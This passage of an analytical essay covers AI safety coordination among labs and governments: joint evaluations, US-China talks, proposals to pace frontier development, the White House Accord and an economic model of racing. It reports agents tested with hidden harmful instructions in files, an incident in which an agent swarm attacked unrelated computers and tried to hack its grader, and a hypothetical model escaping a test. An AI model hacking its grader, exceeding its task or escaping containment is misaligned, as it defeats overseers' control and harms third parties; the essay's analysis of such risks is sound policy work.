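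This arrangement is sensible for flaws and threats. If one lab discovers a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, telling them lets them fix it and reveals little about the lab's own progress. Sharing news of a dangerous capability is different because the recipients are the companies most likely to respond by speeding up. The confidential channel in Ding's model goes to defenders and bypasses the rival, whereas the Forum sends information straight to rivals.

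The Forum's best-known use so far has been to protect its members' technology. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly used it to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models through *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. Sharing these signs may slow those companies, and it has some safety value if the copies lack the original's safeguards. But it doesn't weaken the members' competitive position, so it is little evidence that they would tell each other about an unreleased model like Mythos Preview.

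A government body would be a better recipient for that kind of warning, because it can alert software companies and has no model of its own to improve. In May 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reported. Such agreements could give officials evidence of danger before rivals hear of it, if they keep the evidence secret and have enough staff to act on it.

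Ding's model also gives lawmakers a reason to be careful about requiring labs to publish every dangerous finding. In the example, 60 percent of the reports would come from advanced labs. That is above the rival's break-even point of 50 percent, so the rival would pursue after every report, and each report would raise accident risk by 1 point on balance. A duty to report confidentially to a regulator would provide most of the protection without prompting the rival to pursue. But the public would know less about the most dangerous models and would have to trust the regulator to act. A binding limit on pace would also help, because a rival subject to the limit couldn't exceed it, whatever it learned.

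## Safety cooperation between states, including rivals

Governments share safety knowledge too, sometimes with countries they regard as enemies. Early in the nuclear age, the United States shared both nuclear reactor technology and a lock for nuclear weapons. The lock probably made the world slightly safer, but the reactor programme helped India build a bomb.

### A lock and a reactor

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The United States also shared the basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides wanted to prevent an accidental war and the early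 locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The Americans also didn't need inspectors to check that the Soviets used the design, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop a rogue officer from starting a war. But a government that trusts its locks may be more willing to spread its weapons around. Kennedy's order covered weapons still "to be dispersed" as well as those already with NATO commands. Safety work on AI raises the same worry when it makes a company more willing to release a system.

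Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations in December 1953, offered countries help with nuclear technology if they used it peacefully. It came with the idea of safeguards, meaning inspections and record-keeping to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement came a year before the International Atomic Energy Agency existed and did not provide for inspections. As the reactor ran, plutonium formed in its uranium fuel. India built a plant to extract the plutonium with a chemical process that American scientists had made public, and used the plutonium in a nuclear explosion in May 1974.

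India might have managed this later without help. Scholars also disagree about how often peaceful nuclear technology leads to weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

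The two cases differ most in what the recipient could do if it broke its promises. If the Soviet government had stopped caring about accidents, it would have gained only the design of a lock. India had a reactor, a supply of plutonium and trained scientists. AI safety projects differ in the same way, since a method for stopping a model from copying itself to other computers resembles the lock more than the reactor, and a shared computing cluster resembles the reactor more.

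### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues set out in April 2025 to identify which kinds of AI safety work rivals could share. They considered four risks:

- *Advancing the global frontier.* Safety research may make the best AI systems more capable or easier to deploy, as RLHF did.
- *Advancing a rival.* The results, or access to people and equipment, may help one partner catch up with the other.
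- *Exposing sensitive information.* To study how AI could attack a country's computer networks, for example, researchers may need to know where those networks are weak.
- *Giving openings for harm.* A partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then rated four areas of work against each risk.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes information | Gives openings for harm |
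|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

*Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a country used to train a model. This doesn't improve the model, and the partners can agree in advance on what inspectors may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Even so, an inspector in a data centre may see how its owners protect it, and a country that helps design a checking device could build in a way to cheat. Developing the device in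 the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make cheating harder.

*Protocols* are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They got the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all parties already know. Countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies, but Bucknall and colleagues consider this a small danger.

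*Infrastructure* includes safety research software and shared computers, both of which people can use for other purposes. A partner could train a dangerous model on a shared cluster, although the other partners would be more likely to notice than if it used its own cluster.

*Evaluations* are risky mainly because testers must bring out a model's full abilities. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since put this instruction into some products. A good test of a dangerous ability can also guide a country that wants to build a model with that ability. Tests involving weapons or hacking may also require secret knowledge.

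### Are verification and protocols really safer?

The nuclear record supports the rating for verification. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a treaty that limited the size of tests. The two countries had signed the treaty in 1974, and it came into force in 1990. Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't help anyone train a better model, just as measuring an explosion doesn't help anyone build a bigger bomb.

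*Formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, deserves a higher rating than other kinds of verification. Bucknall and colleagues worry a little that it could reveal unknown properties of a model, but its tools may be a bigger concern, because labs can also use proof-checking programs to check a model's outputs automatically during reinforcement learning. Two countries that built better proof checkers together could therefore speed up AI progress, even if they wanted them only for safety.

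The rating for protocols is too favourable if faster deployment counts. The Model Context Protocol made agents easier to deploy without changing the models. Bucknall and colleagues include easier deployment in their description of the first risk, but rate protocols only by whether the protocols add to existing knowledge. Incident reporting and rules for protecting a model's weights would still probably do little to speed AI up, because neither gives customers much reason to buy more of it.

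The ratings also average over very different projects. Infrastructure includes both a program for running tests, which reveals almost nothing secret, and an international computing cluster, which provides one of the main resources for training a model. Pooling resources doesn't guarantee speed, though. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a fusion project in which rival powers share the costs, is nine years behind schedule. The four areas leave out joint research on training methods like RLHF, the clearest case of safety work making AI more capable.

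A bigger limitation is that Bucknall and colleagues assess only risks and leave benefits to later research. A vague declaration of shared principles would rate as minimal on all four risks, better than joint tests of whether models can help someone make a biological weapon, even though the tests could prevent a disaster and the declaration might achieve nothing. The risks they assess are also to a particular country rather than to the world. The United States may lose if China catches up, but the rest of the world is worse off only if the closer race makes the competitors less careful, or if China uses the technology more dangerously.

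### What the safety institutes did together

Joint tests by government institutes provide some evidence about the area with the second-worst ratings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The tests can show what information joint evaluation reveals, but because China isn't a member, they can't show whether rivals could carry out such evaluations together.

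The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a trial on a single model before the opening meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

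The third and largest exercise tested agents. Institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or steal information. Others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing hidden instructions to do something harmful. Human reviewers judged that the larger model acted safely in about 46 percent of cases and the smaller one in about 23 percent.

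The institutes learned things that one country would have struggled to find out alone. AI judges disagreed with human judges on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. The Canadian team noticed that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but didn't finish it. This was because the agents were worse at using the tools in Farsi, not because they were more cautious, so the team expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

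The pass rate also partly measures ability. Agents often failed innocent tasks because they couldn't use the tools, so a lab that trained a model to score higher would partly be training a more capable agent. The institutes reduced this risk by not naming the models, which left labs with no ranking to compete on and no score to advertise.

A second part of the exercise comes closer to the technique-sharing that worries Bucknall and colleagues. Testers from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two openly released models 119 hacking puzzles and ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time to see what brought out the models' abilities.

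| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to reason step by step, or adding other reasoning instructions | Not significant |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | Not significant |
| Doubling the limit on text processed, from 2.5 to 5 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) | Almost none |
| Making the model's answers more random | Worse for one model, little change for the other |

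Even step-by-step reasoning, which had once improved models so much, made no measurable difference on these puzzles. Someone hoping to build a better hacking agent would have learned little from the results. But this is only modestly reassuring, because the testers tried just two new prompts, their margins of error were wide, and a technique that doesn't help a weak model may help a strong one. They also found that software problems had hindered the models in 13 to 40 percent of failed attempts. One puzzle's instructions named the wrong file, which made four of the ten attempts fail. Fixing such mistakes makes a test more accurate, but also more useful for training.

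In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises on how to bring out a model's abilities. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, adjusting prompts and settings on another 70 to 80 percent of the questions, and keeping the rest for the final test. This stops evaluators from tuning their methods to the questions they report on. A company could use the same procedure to improve a product, but dividing data this way has been standard in machine learning for decades. The four areas also overlap here, since the guidance is a protocol for the part of evaluation that Bucknall and colleagues find risky.

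By then, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network had changed its mandate and dropped "safety" from its name (CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). The purpose stated in the guidance is to help "build trust and support confident adoption" of AI, and the American member promised in NIST (2026) to keep advocating for US interests. Faster adoption is therefore one of the network's intended results, as it is for NIST's programme on agents.

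Members still think some things should stay secret. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal for evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but to withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking, along with what they learn about jailbreaks. That would protect the most dangerous information, but labs could still use the published methods to improve their models' ordinary skills.

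### Inspect

The British institute released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, in May 2024. The network has used it in joint tests alongside Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore. An Inspect test consists mainly of a set of tasks, a *solver* that has the model attempt them, and a *scorer* that marks the results. Because institutes can run the same test in the same way, they can check one another's findings.

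As with SWE-bench, developers can use the same parts to train a model or to check whether a change has improved it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, publishes code that lets customers of Tinker, its service for training models, run Inspect tests on the models they train.

That is a direct use of a government safety tool in capability development, but it has probably saved little time. For several years before Inspect appeared, the research group EleutherAI had offered a free program for running standard language-model tests, and the largest labs have their own. Inspect probably helps small developers most, especially in testing agents, which requires a closed environment and a detailed record of what the agents did. A fair estimate of the speed-up would compare how long small developers take to build and test a model with Inspect and with the next-best free tool.

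### The United States and China in autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have done much less together. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as their first, which presumably means the first under President Trump, who was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

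Xi then visited Washington. According to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. On 26 September the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though the summit brought no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned another round of talks in November on AI's risks and benefits, according to *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (Slashdot, 2026).

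Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2 October 2026). The channel could still survive, because a government can want a way to ask about an accident and still refuse to do research with a rival. But the rejection makes joint work on verification less likely, and any agreement with China of the kind Amodei has proposed would depend on it.

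Refusing to cooperate on safety also does little to keep American knowledge from China. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers in the United States and China work together more than those in any other pair of countries, and that since 2017 Americans writing AI safety papers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's Beijing research lab introduced residual networks, a way of building much deeper neural networks, and won that year's ImageNet contest with them. This ordinary AI research almost certainly did more for capabilities in both countries than all the safety institutes' joint tests.

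The incident channel should speed up AI very little, provided the messages are limited to what the other side needs. If an American model escaped from a test and reached Chinese computers, officials in Beijing would need to know which systems to check, how to recognise the model and how to shut it out, but not how the lab had trained it. Even a careful message would reveal that an American lab had a model capable of escaping, and the Chinese government could tell its own labs. That risk is worth taking once an accident has crossed the border, because Chinese officials would probably discover the model anyway, after it had done more damage. The risk is harder to justify when a lab has seen a dangerous ability only in its own tests and no Chinese computers are yet in danger.

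## Agreements on pace and on safety practice in September 2026

Within 17 days in September 2026, the heads of the leading American labs backed both developing frontier models more slowly and adopting common safety controls that auditors would check. Only the proposal for safety controls became a signed agreement, and it does not limit how fast each company can train its next model.

### Amodei's call to slow down

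In August, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief. Critics asked why the industry needed the government to stop work that companies could stop themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but neither began a formal pause, as the Center for American Progress noted.

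In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to go slower. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

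He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be much more useful now. He is probably right about research on how agents misbehave, but most published safety research has not needed a frontier model.

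The other labs responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development, and that evening Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, but two days earlier Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had come out against slowing down, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

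President Trump rejected the idea, calling its premise a "sick conspiracy" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

### From outside evaluators to a full pause

Amodei's plan has three steps, which labs and governments don't have to take strictly in order. A full pause would go further than any of them.

| Level | What it involves | Who must agree |
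|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check a lab's safety practices, report incidents and assess its training methods as well as its finished models | One lab can start alone |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of progress | The labs, with legal help from governments |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek similar terms with authoritarian ones and check that everyone complies | Governments, including China's |
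| Full pause | Nobody improves frontier models for a time | Every country with a frontier lab, if the pause is to last |

In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition.

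The AI Futures Project would start with a pause, which is its simplest option and the most drastic. The US government would order a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that labs use only internally. The group thinks the government could do this with almost no preparation, and a pause is also the easiest rule to write down. More complicated rules, which work better if officials carry them out well, would come later.

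### What the labs have done

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the September essay, and by November it had begun working with some. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision may cost the company money, but it doesn't limit how fast OpenAI trains models. Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything specific in their statements.

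In November Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time.

METR found in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is a baseline for judging whether the company slows down. The finding mostly covers months before the essay, so it isn't evidence that Amodei has broken his word, but a similar result in October 2027 would be.

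Amodei has long hoped that good practices would spread without an agreement. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work for safety practices, which a rival can copy without falling behind. It works much less well for pace, because rivals benefit when a lab slows down and have little reason to follow. Amodei also admits that his strategy works better when Anthropic leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

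### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it. Each company is to have four layers of protection:

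1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord contains no penalties and no limits on speed, and it doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. It says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

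The Accord's outside auditor resembles the embedded evaluator in Amodei's plan, and Amodei counts the Accord as support for his first step. He compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The auditor can tell the board that a control has failed, but if the board does nothing, the Accord gives no one the power to stop the lab.

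### How Gan's model works

In November Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked whether the Accord would slow the labs down. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It has four parts:

1. *The research share.* Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety gets 5 percent, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability research.
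2. *The shared hazard.* Danger builds up with each month that a powerful model exists and with each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.
3. *The contest.* One lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving earlier helps but doesn't guarantee victory. Three level labs each have a one-in-three chance, while a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance.
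4. *The choice.* Each lab picks the research share that is best for itself, given what its rivals are doing.

Suppose one of three labs considers arriving a month later. Waiting costs it 0.25 percent of its expected value because later income is worth less, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize falls. In return, catastrophe becomes less likely. But this lab causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so its own delay brings only a third of the safety that it would bring if every lab did the same. The lab will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 points. In general, this hurdle is:

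hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds (7.5 percent a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half).

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so none loses ground to the others and each gets the full reduction in hazard. The safety benefit they require to accept a month's delay falls to 0.25 points, one thirty-third of what they would require without the rule.

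### What competition costs in the model

These are the main results when every lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety.

| Case | Share for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed didn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
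| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule that produces 69 months is close to a pause, because labs would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability research for nearly six years. The row with a 12-month limit is a better guide to what governments might agree to, and it still shows almost an even chance of disaster.

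Gan represents the Accord's audits as a push for more safety research. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule that limits speed would lower it to 4.1 percent. The speed limit accounts for nearly all of that further drop, since the common rule gives 5.8 percent even with the ordinary 5 percent safety share.

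The extra safety research achieves less than it could because the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would have been about 46 percent. The model exaggerates this response because it ignores what customers pay. The labs can therefore put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into capabilities, even though this leaves none for serving customers.

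If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, it achieves about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. The other two labs slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Even this depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

### Which inputs are assumed

Some of the inputs to these figures are judgments the AI Futures Project made in a worked example, and the rest are Gan's own assumptions, so none of the figures is a forecast.

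| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe if the government caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project; Gan treats it as the effect of a 12-month pause |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Gan's assumption |
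| Racing labs' shares for capability and safety research | 50% and 5% | Gan's assumption |
| Prize | Half the industry's value | Gan's assumption |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of a head start | A year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 | Chosen so that racing labs pick 50% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the results, because the model assumes that competition makes labs spend half their computing power on capability research. It then calculates how valuable a head start would have to be to explain that share. The 18 months and the 75 percent for racing labs are therefore inputs, while the figures for a common rule are results.

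A common rule is still safer than racing under some large changes to the model's assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. But if the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model can't explain why labs would spend as little as half their computing power on research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but this version of the model may well not apply to the views of many researchers.

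The common rule also maximises the labs' joint value rather than the public's welfare. Counting everyone a catastrophe would kill would favour going even slower, but counting the patients AI might cure would favour going faster, since the difference between 18 and 69 months would matter to them.

### Would publishing everything slow the labs down?

In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule, even if the rule were not in place. No lab could get ahead, so research would not improve its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every lab's models, so that lab would face the full hazard of its own work.

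This is almost the opposite of the usual worry that sharing techniques speeds up AI. Both can be true, because shared findings make research more productive but also reduce the return on funding it. Which effect is stronger depends on how complete the sharing is.

Gan identifies three ways in which real sharing falls short. Labs publish late, which gives them a head start. They keep some research private, so they can still gain by speeding up. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Partial sharing could easily be worse than none, since rivals would get useful techniques while every lab still had a reason to race. RLHF spread in roughly this way, with labs publishing the method but keeping their data, models and engineering private.

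### Does an overhang cancel the delay?

Chips that pile up during a slowdown could undo some of the delay. In Gan's model, halving every lab's research share delays the end of the period only from 18 months to 22.1. For a research share x, the length in months is:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x))

Halving research stretches 18 months to 22.1 rather than 36. This is partly due to diminishing returns, because the model assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. With a constant supply of computing power, the 18 months would become about 25.5. Growth in computing power then cuts this to 22.1 months, so the overhang cancels a little under half of the delay.

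It takes back less of the safety benefit. The table gives the results when every lab uses the same research share.

| Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |

Suppose instead that all the labs stop capability research completely for the first year and then go at full speed. They restart with four times as much computing power, and the model's equations imply that they finish only about five months later than without a pause. The chance of catastrophe still falls to about 52 percent, because they have done a year of safety research before building the most dangerous models. If computing power had also stopped growing during the pause, the chance would have fallen to 40 percent. The overhang cancels more than half of the delay but only about a third of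 the reduction in risk.

However, the model may understate the danger of a jump in capability. In the model, a step from one level of capability to the next is equally hazardous whether it takes a week or a year, apart from the safety knowledge that labs gain in the meantime. People who fear an overhang often worry about the week-long step in particular, because it would leave no time to notice that something had gone wrong.

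It probably overstates how many chips labs would accumulate during a long slowdown. If computing power doubled every six months for 69 months, labs would have about 2,900 times as much as they started with. Investors are unlikely to pay for that while models barely improve.

A rule could also avoid much of the problem by limiting the amount of computing power that labs may use for capability research, instead of the share. When computing power doubles every six months, a lab that halves its research share is back to its original amount of research computing in six months. A limit on the amount would prevent this for as long as it lasted, and governments could then raise the limit gradually to avoid a sudden jump at the end.

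In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) goes further and argues that slower AI development would be smoother and therefore faster overall. If a serious accident would lead governments to shut labs down for years, preventing it could make powerful AI arrive sooner. This is possible, but safety advocates should welcome such a speed-up because it would come from avoiding the accident.

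### Is a common pace a cartel?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal among the largest labs to delay better products looks a lot like such an agreement, and the antitrust suit *Buist v. Anthropic* has brought the issue to court. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

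Their suspicion has some historical support. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The carmakers had presented the programme as cooperation for the public good, but the government alleged that it let each company avoid spending money on cleaner cars without fear that a rival would get ahead. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

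Good intentions are not a reliable defence either. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that companies can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, a claim close to the argument for pacing.

Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standards work against the harm to competition, instead of condemning the work automatically. Gan suggests separating safety standards and limits on research from agreements on prices or output. A slowdown in research also frees computing power for customers, who might get cheaper or faster service while they wait for better AI. The model contains no prices,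 so it can't show whether customers would be better off.

The best option is for a government to set the pace by law. Companies can jointly ask for such a law without breaking antitrust rules, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. A law also gives the public some say over the limit. A broad antitrust exemption would let labs negotiate in private about how hard to compete, which is more freedom than they need to set a pace for frontier AI development.

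### Concentrated power

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objects to the concentration of power. If every lab slows down equally, the leading labs stay ahead. They would also have the most influence over the rules, and could write tests that only a very large company could afford.

Gan's model doesn't address this objection, and its results could even encourage concentration. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs and 81 percent with four, so a regulator who cared only about that number would favor mergers. The model leaves out what two companies might do with so much power. Limiting only the largest training projects would let smaller labs catch up, but it would also put more labs at the frontier, which in the model makes racing worse once the limit ends. Preventing accidents conflicts here with preventing a few companies from becoming too powerful.

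Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects in particular to Amodei's role. Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Amodei has a financial interest in how the industry slows down. That is a good reason not to let him decide the pace, but it gives little reason to doubt that the pace is too fast.

### China and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

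The dare is a poor test of sincerity. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone gives up much of its chance at the prize and achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. A lab could therefore refuse to go first whether it sincerely wanted a common rule or only wanted to burden its competitors. A better test would be whether labs support a law with penalties that would cost them money, and whether they keep supporting it once legislators fill in the details.

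Sacks's point about China is stronger, and Amodei largely accepts it. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian regimes. The model gives some idea of how much the labs could reduce risk by using their lead to delay. If they have a one-year lead and use all of it, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. If they have only six months and use all of it, the chance is about 62 percent.

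Chinese labs may not keep up their pace if American labs slow down. *America First* points out a tension between the popular claims that China will overtake the United States and that Chinese progress depends on copying public American models. If the second claim is true, slower American progress would also slow China, even without a treaty. The effect would be only partial because Chinese labs also do original research, and copying might stop mattering once they caught up.

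Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has a tenfold advantage in computing power and that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This is a good defence of measures like the Accord's audits, but not of a year's delay, which is a much larger concession. It is hard to justify a delay that long without Amodei's third step, but Trump rejected working with China on AI safety within days of signing the Accord.

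### Does the Accord give racing a licence?

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On this view, the Accord lets labs race with the government's approval and point to their audits if anyone objects.

Gan's results support part of the charge. The Accord doesn't change what a lab gains from speed, and it could lead labs to do more research by making research safer. But in the model, the extra racing undoes only part of the benefit, so the audits still lower the chance of catastrophe if they increase safety work. Nobody has yet shown that they do, and an audit can lead a company to improve its paperwork instead.

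The more serious possibility is that the Accord eased the pressure on Congress and prevented a binding law, in which case it may have increased risk even if every audit worked. In mid-September members of Congress were pressing for action on AI before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. But a strong law was unlikely in 2026 even without the Accord, because Trump opposed pacing and a law would have needed his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

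The Accord could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce. Its auditors could record how much computing power each lab uses for capability research, which any common rule would require. They would need to define capability research carefully, because the same work can serve several purposes. The computer activity of an agent writing research code for a lab may look like that of an agent serving a customer, and in 2017 a lab could honestly have listed RLHF as safety work.

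## How to judge whether a coordination effort is net safe

Researchers can sincerely call a project safety work and still be wrong about its effect on risk, so people who fund, join or regulate joint projects need a better test than the label. Several published criteria help, but most apply to a single method or technology, and none can be used to decide how much capabilities speed-up a safety gain is worth.

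### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their advice about measuring both safety and general capability into a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers fill in for their own papers. They have to explain how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and describe one way in which it could hasten capabilities or catastrophe. They then tick a box for each of these that applies:

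- The work advances tasks that capability researchers usually work on.
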